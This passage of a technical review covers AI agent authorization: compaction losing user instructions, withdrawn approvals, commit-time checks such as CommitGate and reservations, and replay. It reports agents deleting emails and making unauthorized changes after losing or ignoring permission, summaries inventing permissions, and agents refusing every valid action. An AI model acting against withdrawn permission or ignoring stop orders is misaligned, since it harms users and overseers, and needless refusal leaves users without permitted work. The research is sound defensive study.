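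Exact approvals also don't protect against a harmful combination of permitted steps. Suppose a user forbids an agent from sharing salaries outside the company. The agent copies salary figures into a report and later emails the report to a client. The user might approve each step, because the first prompt doesn't mention the client and the second doesn't mention salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the second prompt show the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the two steps, with links to the supporting records. Prompts this long would have to be rare for people to read them carefully.

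## Do agents notice when their permissions have changed?

An approval that matches an action exactly can still be out of date. If the user cancels an approved payment to Bob on the bank's website, the issuer's record changes immediately, but the agent's prompt still contains the approval. The agent learns of the cancellation only if the harness adds a notice to the prompt or the agent checks the current status with a service.

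The prompt can fall behind the issuer's record in several ways. The agent may have read the approval hundreds of tool calls ago. The harness may have replaced the start of the session with a summary that includes the payment but leaves out "only after I've checked the invoice". The approval may come from notes the agent saved in last week's session. Or the bank may have sent a notice that never reached the prompt.

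### An instruction lost in a large inbox

Most harnesses, like Codex, shorten a long history, usually by replacing it with a model-written summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

Willison (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post by Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent then lost the instruction and began deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

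The compaction diagnosis is Yue's own, and the post doesn't include the summary. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, because Yue sent them after it happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent later edited its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

The incident led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to run a similar task 100 times in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act until instructed. The harness compacted each session once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

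The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It deleted emails in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore the main cause of the deletions, though the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the instruction in its context.

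Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, warns users about the same problem. If a user types "don't push until I review", the automated reviewer blocks attempts to push code, but this protection can disappear when compaction removes the message. The agent and its reviewer can therefore lose the instruction at the same time. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic advises users to save a rule that always asks for approval or always blocks, which the harness applies before it consults the reviewer.

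### Which rules survive a summary

Loss rates vary widely between studies. In Wang and colleagues' larger set of tests, the methods they tried kept an average of 17% of users' standing instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user instructions from 44 real Claude Code sessions. Much of the gap probably comes from the material. Wang and colleagues mostly inserted instructions into long histories, some stitched together from unrelated conversations. They also used smaller models. Both teams used language models to judge what a summary had kept, and a second judge raised Salle and colleagues' estimate of the loss from 19% to 24.5%.

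In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, compared with 37% of those about what the agent should leave alone and 36% of those about how it should work. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover its goal by rereading its own files, but a limit on its permissions, such as "don't touch the billing code", may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the previous one. Salle and colleagues also ran long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. The cheating began before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that losing rules caused it.

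In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do once a rule is gone from their context. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or a $100 spending limit, and later asked them to break it. None did so while the rule was in view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a check on GLM-5.1, the model broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary.

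The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Where the rule was stored also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry, but didn't increase when it was in the system message, which many harnesses don't compact. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which makes them more likely to omit a rule.

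Chen found that keeping rules outside the summary helps, as did Wang and colleagues. Chen's harness put the rule back after every compaction, and no model then broke it in the main test. Wang and colleagues' program copied out the user's constraints and attached them to the summary, preserving over 90% of them. Training may help too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and improved after being trained to do so. But even a perfectly preserved instruction records only what the user wanted when it was written, so the agent can't learn from it that the user has since withdrawn an approval.

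### Summaries and memories that add permission

An agent can also write down a permission that it doesn't have. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with office and coding tasks that had a separate ledger of what was allowed. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary kept the approval and left out the withdrawal. A fresh instance of the agent, given only the system prompt and the summary, renamed the folder in two of four runs. It never did so when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

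Summaries rarely contained false permissions. Chu's AI readers confirmed one in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. The readers examined only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Across two sets of follow-up runs, agents that received a summary with a false permission acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. That fell to 7 when the false sentence was removed and to zero when the agent had the full history. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Two larger open models also wrote false permissions, in 12 summaries, but the agents that received them never acted on them.

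Invented restrictions were more common, appearing in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries for the same two small models. They lead an agent to ask for approval it doesn't need. Chu cites an OpenAI report of a similar case in training, where one instance of a model followed restrictions that the previous instance had made up. A vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," caused part of the problem in Chu's tests. Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On tasks not used to develop the fix, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed.

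The same errors can carry over into later sessions through an agent's saved memory. For example, "pay Bob $500 every month" could be the user's instruction or a line from an email the agent read. If the agent saves only the sentence, it can't later tell which. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests this by giving agents the same remembered statement with and without its source. Chu reports that including the source sharply reduced unauthorised actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) shows that agents' own notes can create permissions that were never in the history, with no attacker involved.

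Claude Code loads notes written by the user and notes written by Claude at the start of each session. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells users to install a *hook*, a small program that the harness runs before the tool, to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

### When an approval changes during a task

The most direct evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro, who changed permissions while agents were working. The study tested five models on 18 short synthetic tasks using local services: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The system prompt told each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. An agent could make at most 16 requests to the model, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the results.

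Just after the agent first prepared or wrote its change, the owner of a service either withdrew the approval or altered a fact that the approval depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the current status at any time. Each task had two such changes, which gives 36 runs per model for each of these three signal settings. The two changes under three signal settings, plus two versions in which nothing changed, make eight conditions. Santos-Grueiro ran all eight with and without a permission check at the service, for 16 in total.

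The table shows how often an agent completed its task with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
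| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. They also reduced the problem for Gemma and Qwen, although in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures the model sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which an agent had behaved identically until the change, and unauthorised completions fell for all five models.

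A status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT nearly always did, and almost stopped making unauthorised changes. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs, and its failures fell only from 30 to 22. Designers can't assume that agents will check such a tool before acting.

Without a signal, some failures can't be blamed on the agent, because its ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes, such as a newer version of a document or an earlier step that was no longer complete. GPT made an unauthorised completion after 8 of these 14 changes, Sonnet after 9, Qwen after 11 and Gemma after 13, while Fable did so after 6 of the 11 it answered. The other 22 changes withdrew the approval itself or cancelled the agent's line of work, which no tool in this condition could show. They account for 17 of GPT's 25 failures. The agents often failed to look when looking would have helped, but most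 of the failures followed changes that their tools couldn't reveal.

Anthropic's API refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under a cybersecurity filter that also catches harmless work, so Fable's figures cover only part of the study. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample.

The study also can't show how often permissions change during real work. Each task ran once per condition, and Santos-Grueiro designed both the tasks and the permission rules. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may check more often, but even a better model couldn't detect a withdrawal that its tools don't reveal.

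### Refusing harmless actions

An agent could avoid every unauthorised change by refusing to do anything, so a test must also check whether it carries out permitted actions. Santos-Grueiro did this in a second study with 54 synthetic tasks. Just before the agent's final decision, the software showed it whether the records behind the action were still valid. The agent then had to commit or abort without checking again.

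| Model | Committed despite an invalid record | Refused a valid action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 32 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs) | 8 of 128 | 7 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 29 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 0 of 54 |

Qwen committed almost everything and appeared to succeed in 262 of 270 runs, but only 55 of those successes were authorised. GPT refused every valid action, saying that it first needed to recheck, which the study didn't allow. In the service study, where they could use tools, GPT and Sonnet each completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. Their refusals therefore seem to come largely from the restricted choice they were given. The name of the option to go ahead, `safe_commit`, may also have influenced the answers.

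### Full marks for unauthorised changes

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks such as returning an order. Its official scorer for the retail tasks compares the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of these tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account holder could withdraw.

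In one condition, the agent's permission was withdrawn immediately before its first change to the database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit. The agents had no chance to notice the withdrawal, so this result is better evidence about the scoring than about the agents. Only a check by the service at the moment of the change could have stopped it. When a status query returned a notice of withdrawal, every model that saw the notice did not make the change, but Qwen never made the query.

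Three tasks are too few to estimate how many benchmark successes would be unauthorised in practice. But the result shows that a high score is no evidence that an agent respects withdrawn permissions. A developer who selects agents by such scores gives no credit to one that stops when it loses permission. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation alongside task success.

### Finding another permitted route

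An agent that loses its permission may still be able to do something useful. To test this, Santos-Grueiro asked agents built on OpenHands to fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test and publish the result. The owner had separately approved publication to *production*, the live version, and *staging*, a trial version. The release instructions named a command for checking the approval and told the agent to use staging if it lost approval for production.

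GPT, Fable and Sonnet each ran four times in each condition. When the owner silently withdrew the production approval and the service checked only that the code was consistent, the agents published to production without permission in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval, it refused the attempts to publish to production. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. None had used the status command before first trying to publish. When the agents could see the withdrawal, they published to staging in all 12 runs.

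Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of 32 runs and mostly ran out of steps, even when nothing had changed. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how they respond to a lost approval.

The OpenHands agents had a named fallback to follow, so the test doesn't show that they could have found one themselves. The service study was more demanding. Among the runs where the service checked permissions, each model had 42 in which it could recover by, for example, renewing an outdated fact or finishing an incomplete step. GPT recovered in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable recovered in all 29 runs that its provider answered. In another 66 runs per model, the owner had withdrawn the permission without replacing it, and the right response was to stop.

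## How can a service check permission at the moment of action?

An agent that checks its permission just before acting can still act without permission. Suppose it confirms that the user approved Bob's payment, but the user cancels a second later, and the agent then sends the money anyway because it doesn't check again. Programmers knew this problem, called a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, from operating systems long before AI agents. A program would check a file by name, and somebody would put a different file under that name before the program opened it. The usual remedy was to combine the check and the use into one operation, so nothing could happen in between.

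### Changed records and web pages

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of this failure in agents. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs for testing agents. They judged that the agent could go wrong in 56 of them if a record changed between the call that read it and a later call that relied on it. They did not attack the agents, so 56 is a count of opportunities for attack.

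The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences when it examined the benchmark's model answers, and 14% when it examined the agent's own plans. Merging two risky calls into one tool worked much better, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the average gap between the calls shrank by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. (The paper doesn't explain why this share is so much lower than the share of risky plans.)

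Web pages can change while an agent is deciding what to click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe how an advertisement on the Forbes home page can load over a link that an agent is about to click. They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. In one case, the user wanted a ticket for at most $600. The agent saw a price of $500 and clicked "buy", but by then the price was $700.

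All ten agents failed every case in which a figure changed or a code expired. Three handled moving buttons correctly because they selected each button by its identity rather than its screen position.

Jiang and colleagues then wrote a program that watches the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if something relevant changes. An agent that had failed all 14 cases passed all of them once the program was added, with ten runs of each. A warning in the prompt had made no difference. The program still leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of thinking time before. An attacker would find it hard to time a change to fall within this gap, but browsers offer no way to close it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click that only goes through if the button hasn't changed. Their program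 may also stop an agent needlessly when an advertisement refreshes.

The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* listed only these two papers on the subject.

### When only the approval changes

Both studies deal with changes to the thing the agent acts on. Web services can already partly defend against such changes with conditional requests. An agent that has read version 7 of a support ticket can ask the service to edit the ticket only if it is still at version 7. The service checks the version and makes the edit in one step.

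Checking the ticket's version doesn't help if the approver withdraws the approval without anyone changing the ticket. The ticket is still at version 7, so the service makes the edit. This is how the software release in Santos-Grueiro's example went ahead after its owner had withdrawn approval.

A withdrawal of permission also has to reach every place that checks it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes an agent that used a file server and a database through MCP. When both received the withdrawal, they refused the agent's next call. When the notice to the file server went missing, the database refused but the file server changed the file, and delivering the notice late couldn't undo the change. This test covered two actions in one workflow, so it shows only that the failure can happen. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that work started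 under the old permission, such as a subagent or a queued request, may take effect after the withdrawal, so the system has to find and stop that work too.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called *commit-time authorization* (CTA). A service may carry out an action only if, at the moment of commit, at least one complete justification for that exact action is valid. A justification has up to five parts, shown here for an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42:

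| Part | What it has to show | For ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action has done so and hasn't withdrawn | Approval 3 allows the change of status |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Finished dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The approval process is complete |
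| Exact binding | The request matches the approved action | The request has the right ticket, operation and content |
| Eligible path | The agent or process making the request may still do so | No condition in this case |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It can leave out the other parts if they don't matter for the action. In symbols, with slightly simplified notation, a justification *J* consists of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and a path *e*, and *c* is the exact action:

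Valid(*J*) = Complete(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

CTA = ∃ *J* ∈ *C* : Valid(*J*)

The sign ∧ means "and". The second line means that the set *C* of available justifications contains at least one valid *J*. *Complete* means that every part the policy requires appears exactly once. *Trusted* means that each part comes from a service entitled to state it. *Coherent* means that all the parts refer to the same justification. The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table, and the service checks them against its records at commit time.

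### Two approvals that together permit nothing

Without the *Coherent* condition, a service can accept an action that nobody currently approves. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a manager gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
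|---|---|---|
| Ticket version it was for | 7 | 8 |
| Is the ticket still at that version? | No | Yes |
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No |

Neither approval is valid, but a service could still change the ticket if it checks each requirement separately and accepts evidence from any approval. It would find that approval 3 is in force and that the premise from approval 4 names the current version. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but the only approval still in force is for version 7, and version 8 might contain a new customer message that would have changed the manager's mind.

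CTA requires a single justification to supply every part, while the checklist allows different justifications to supply different parts. CTA rejects the mixture because the two pieces name different justifications. If the manager hadn't withdrawn approval 4, CTA would accept that approval's justification and ignore the outdated one. Santos-Grueiro produced this failure only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 vendor advisories in the same paper involves it, so there is no evidence yet that it has affected a real product.

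### Checking and writing in one step

Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, sits in front of the service and looks for a valid justification. Its evidence consists of signed statements that a trusted program collects from the services responsible for each fact. The agent can propose which justification to use, but it can't supply or alter the evidence.

A positive result from CommitGate can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the bank's software confirms the approval at noon, the user cancels 50 milliseconds later, and the money moves 50 milliseconds after that. Another check just before the transfer would catch this cancellation, but not one made between that check and the transfer. Adding checks shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

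To remove the gap between checking and writing, the sink has to do both in one *atomic* step, which no other change can interrupt. A database can do this by locking the approval record until the transfer is complete. The bank then refuses the transfer if a cancellation came first, and any later cancellation is too late. A service that performs this full check itself doesn't need CommitGate for safety, but CommitGate can still refuse requests early if they would fail anyway and report which evidence is missing.

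Developers often can't change the service their agent uses. *Matoi* (2026) describes a trial with the code-hosting site GitHub in which the system recorded its authorization immediately before sending each request. GitHub then made the change in a separate step, so the approver could still withdraw approval while the request was in transit.

An atomic check also protects only the requests that go through it. An agent that controls a computer might be able to change the same ticket by clicking a button, typing a command, running a script or calling an MCP tool. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore requires an exact inventory of these routes and verification that each one passes through a protected sink.

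### When another service holds the approval

A bank can lock its own records, but it can't lock an approval that a different company keeps. For this case, Santos-Grueiro uses a *reservation*, a short-lived permission for one exact action:

1. The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate selected.
2. It issues a reservation that names the grant, the exact action and the resource version, and contains an expiry time and a nonce.
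3. The bank checks the reservation and records its nonce as used, in the same step as the payment.

The bank no longer has to ask about the approval at the moment of payment, but if the user cancels after step 2, the reservation will still work until it expires. In one test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, with expiry at tick 12. The user withdrew the approval at tick 11, and the reservation remained usable through tick 12. The sink refused it at tick 13.

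The payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the most that either clock can differ from the true time. If the approval service's clock is ε fast, it sets the expiry ε too late. If the bank's clock is ε slow, the bank accepts the reservation for another ε. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, the maximum delay is eleven seconds.

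A late change to a dependency or to the agent's eligibility doesn't affect the reservation either, because the approval service checks both only in step 1. Withdrawal would take effect immediately only if the approval service could cancel reservations or the two services coordinated each commit.

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) measured a similar delay in a system whose gateways could decide locally for a limited time. Under normal conditions, the gateways disagreed about the current rules for 174 milliseconds, within the design's maximum of 385. When a clock exceeded its assumed limit, a gateway that relied on time alone acted about 26 milliseconds too early. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate clocks, as timestamps did in older protocols.

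### What each defence stopped

Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small test systems: a browser application, a ticket service, and a service that lets one branch of an agent's work publish a result. Each defence was tested on each system in four cases where the action was authorised and four where it wasn't, for 96 runs in total.

| Defence | Authorised actions carried out | Unauthorised actions carried out |
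|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Checking the resource again before the call | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Full atomic check by the service | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same atomic check | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The second check of the resource missed every change that happened after the check. It also missed forged evidence and most incomplete evidence. The last two rows are the same because both rely on the service's atomic check for safety.

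Another 300 runs used separate approval and ticket services. The ticket stayed the same throughout, and only the approval changed:

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acts | Acts |
| Conditional request on the ticket's version | Acts | Acts |
| Agent's software checks both services | Refuses | Acts |
| Staged check of both services, not atomic | Refuses | Acts |
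| CommitGate with a reservation | Refuses | Refuses |

All five defences also carried out the action when the approval was valid and when a fresh approval had replaced an old one. Each of the 20 combinations gave the same result in all 15 runs. The five models only copied out a prepared request, so the runs amount to 20 distinct cases and provide little evidence about the models. In every case the withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation, so these runs didn't test the leftover period of τ + 2ε.

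A more realistic test used LangChain, the agent framework that doesn't reread the approval policy when a tool runs. Five models chose their own tools to work on tickets, and the owner changed something while a write was waiting to run. In the 23 runs that reached this point, unmodified LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes without authority. The models couldn't have prevented this, because LangChain gives them no turn between the owner's change and the write. With one check added in LangChain and another in the ticket service's write step, the system refused all 28. After a refusal, the four larger models always read the ticket again, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

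One of the LangChain failures happened without any outside change. All five models put two approved edits to the same ticket into one message. The first edit moved the ticket to a new version, so the approval for the second edit no longer applied. LangChain made both edits, but the protected version refused the second.

### Delay and competition for the same record

CommitGate added little delay when Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that applied the same rules. Its initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average. The complete process, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate added less than one. Putting the approval and ticket services on separate machines added two to three milliseconds. The comparison doesn't measure how much time the reservation itself adds, since both programs used one.

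Short reservations can expire before the agent's software uses them. The next table shows how many actions went through when 16 workers acted at once:

| Reservation lifetime | Different tickets, services on one machine | Different tickets, services on two machines | Same ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 95.50% | 96.75% | 6.25% |
| 300 milliseconds | 99.95% | 100% | Not tested |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 6.25% |

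When all 16 workers want to change the same ticket, only one (6.25%) can succeed. The first change creates a new version, and the other 15 reservations are for the old one. Giving those reservations a longer lifetime wouldn't help, so the 15 workers have to read the ticket again and get new approval.

The agent's own software can also be the bottleneck. In an earlier test on a desktop computer, one program handled all 16 workers and typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none of the reservations with a 100-millisecond lifetime worked. An operator has to choose a lifetime long enough to cover ordinary delays, but a longer lifetime also means that a permission can remain usable for longer after it is withdrawn.

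A service can also block valid actions because of unrelated changes, as happened when any edit to a ticket cancelled its approval. The design in *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) has the same drawback because it uses one version number for all its evidence. In Santos-Grueiro's test of nine harmless cases, a service-wide counter blocked all nine, while a check limited to the facts behind each action allowed them all.

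### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main properties of CTA in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In the model, every action that goes through a protected sink has a complete, valid justification at the moment of commit. A reservation works only once, only for its exact action, and only within τ + 2ε. These results depend on several assumptions:

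- Every protected action goes through the sink, and the sink checks and writes in one step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The services that sign the evidence are honest, never reuse an identifier, and record the version that was current at the time of approval.
- Nobody can forge a signature, the clocks stay within their limits, and the sink never loses its list of used nonces.

The policy assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because somebody has to work out which facts the approval depends on for each kind of action. A proof in Lean confirmed that a sink with an incomplete policy can carry out a forbidden action even if its check is atomic. Something similar happened in the tests, where the protected services accepted a grant for a different action when it contained only an approval number. Including the whole action in the signed grant fixed this with about 30 lines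 of code.

The proofs cover a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that the Python programs match it. The model also leaves out crashes and policy changes. Santos-Grueiro notes that the two prototypes with separate services don't meet the honesty assumption as stated. In one, for example, the justification uses the ticket version the agent saw, which matched the approved version only because the tests were set up that way.

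### CONTINUITY

An action can also change on its way to the sink. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to "merchant 9". After a policy check approves the payment, another program looks up the merchant's account number. If that program substitutes an attacker's account and signs the result, the bank receives a valid signature on an approved type of payment. *CONTINUITY* requires each program to sign a record of what it changed, and a trusted directory to confirm the account number. Just before acting, the sink checks again that the permission is current, unused and made for this exact action.

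Zheng and Yang tested the system on 2,560 simulated attacks covering 32 kinds of fault, and none succeeded. It also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones to a person. A partial version, which checked policy at the start and bound the final action to a permit, let 65.6% of the attacks through. A complete pass through the system typically took about seven milliseconds. Zheng and Yang designed the attacks themselves and used no language model, so, as they point out, the result shows that the software implements its rules. Their sink also kept its records in memory, where an atomic step is easy, whereas a real service has to handle crashes and simultaneous requests.

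### AID-Guard

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) compares the request with the approved one at commit and has the outside provider confirm that the resource hasn't changed. If the provider can include the authorization in its own transaction, permission can be withdrawn up to the moment of the action. Otherwise, it can be withdrawn only until AID-Guard saves the request for sending. A later withdrawal blocks new requests but can't recall that one. AID-Guard also tracks requests whose outcome is unknown, so that a retry doesn't repeat the action.

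In 210 trials with the test version of the payment service Stripe, every result matched the prediction. In a simulated environment, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks submitted by a fully compromised agent and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. A typical request took 6.8 seconds with AID-Guard and 2.9 without it. AID-Guard also prevented much useful work when each approval covered one exact call. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. In a later set of runs, approvals that allowed up to three calls of a given type raised DeepSeek's total from 12 to 22 and Qwen's from 17 to 26, and no attack succeeded. Tong and colleagues caution that the models' answers vary from run to run, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

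### BSC-R and the dispute over CommitGate

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents BSC-R, which ties a single-use permission to the exact action and to a list of facts about the authorization, such as the policy and who delegated the task. The sink, the component that carries out the action, compares all of these with current records before it acts. In a test with 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 became invalid between approval and commit. BSC-R blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid actions. A version that compared only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid actions, and one that compared only the authorization let through 39.0%.

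An early version of BSC-R also compared the authorization record's internal identifier. The software that made these records sometimes replaced a record with an equivalent one that had a new identifier, so BSC-R refused valid actions. Shu then removed the identifier from the comparison.

On CONTINUITY's 2,560 attacks, BSC-R let 25% through. Most of these involved facts that weren't on its list, such as where data came from. Shu also ran a "CommitGuard-faithful" program, which let 44.5% through. Santos-Grueiro takes this to be someone else's version of CommitGate and replies that it used a different policy and sink. Santos-Grueiro also says the attacks test properties outside the CTA contract, such as the origin of data and changes made on the way.

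The reply is fair but incomplete. CTA enforces only the facts that a policy declares, so a score on these attacks depends heavily on who wrote the policy. An operator also can't rely on CommitGate to notice a fact that the policy left out, and BSC-R's own result shows how easily a policy can omit one. Running the original CommitGate on the same attacks, with a policy written for them, would show how much of the 44.5% comes from the design.

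Santos-Grueiro also compared the designs on a set of basic cases, running CONTINUITY's code and judging AID-Guard and BSC-R from their published descriptions:

| Situation | CTA | CONTINUITY | AID-Guard | BSC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval withdrawn after an earlier check | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Approval in force, but the ticket has changed | Refuses | Acts | Refuses | Not stated |
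| One approval outdated, another valid | Acts | Acts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Approval withdrawn while a reservation or permit is unexpired | Acts until expiry | Refuses | Not stated | Not stated |

The AID-Guard column assumes a provider that can include the authorization in its own transaction. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases, which suit CTA, but CTA doesn't do best in all of them. CONTINUITY rechecks the original approval at the sink, so it stops an action that a CTA reservation would still allow. This requires the sink to have up-to-date access to the approval records, and reservations are meant for services without that access.

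## Why can a single-use token still let an action happen twice?

Even if a bank refuses every token it has already accepted, it can still pay Bob twice on one approval, because the issuer may give the agent a second token. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*, which means carrying out one authorization more times than its budget allows, even though each token is new. A lost message is enough to cause it, without a thief or a cancelled approval.

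### One approval and two payments

Suppose the user approves a single payment of $500 to Bob:

1. The issuer creates a single-use token, T1.
2. The agent presents T1. The bank pays Bob and marks T1 as used.
3. The bank's confirmation gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether the payment went through.
4. The agent asks the issuer again for permission to pay Bob $500.
5. The issuer compares the request with the user's approval, finds a match and creates T2.
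6. The agent presents T2. The bank has never seen T2, so it pays Bob another $500.

Each token worked only once, but one approval led to two payments. The bank recorded tokens and the issuer recorded approvals, and neither recorded how many payments the approval had already produced. The second request would also pass a comparison with the approved action, because the two are identical, and a check that the approval is still in force, because the user never withdrew it.

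### Uncertain results in remote calls

Programmers met this problem when they began to run procedures on other computers. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) described a system at Xerox that made such a call look like an ordinary one. If the call returned a result, the procedure had run exactly once, but after an error the caller couldn't tell whether it had run once or not at all.

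The system numbered the calls from each process, and the receiving machine used these numbers to discard duplicate calls that the network software had sent.

However, each number covered only one call. If a program got an error and made the call again, the second call had a new number, so the receiving machine ran it. *End to end arguments in system design* (2022), a set of notes on another paper from 1984, explains that the network handles an application's own retries as new messages, so the application has to recognise them itself. The agent's request for T2 is a retry of this kind.

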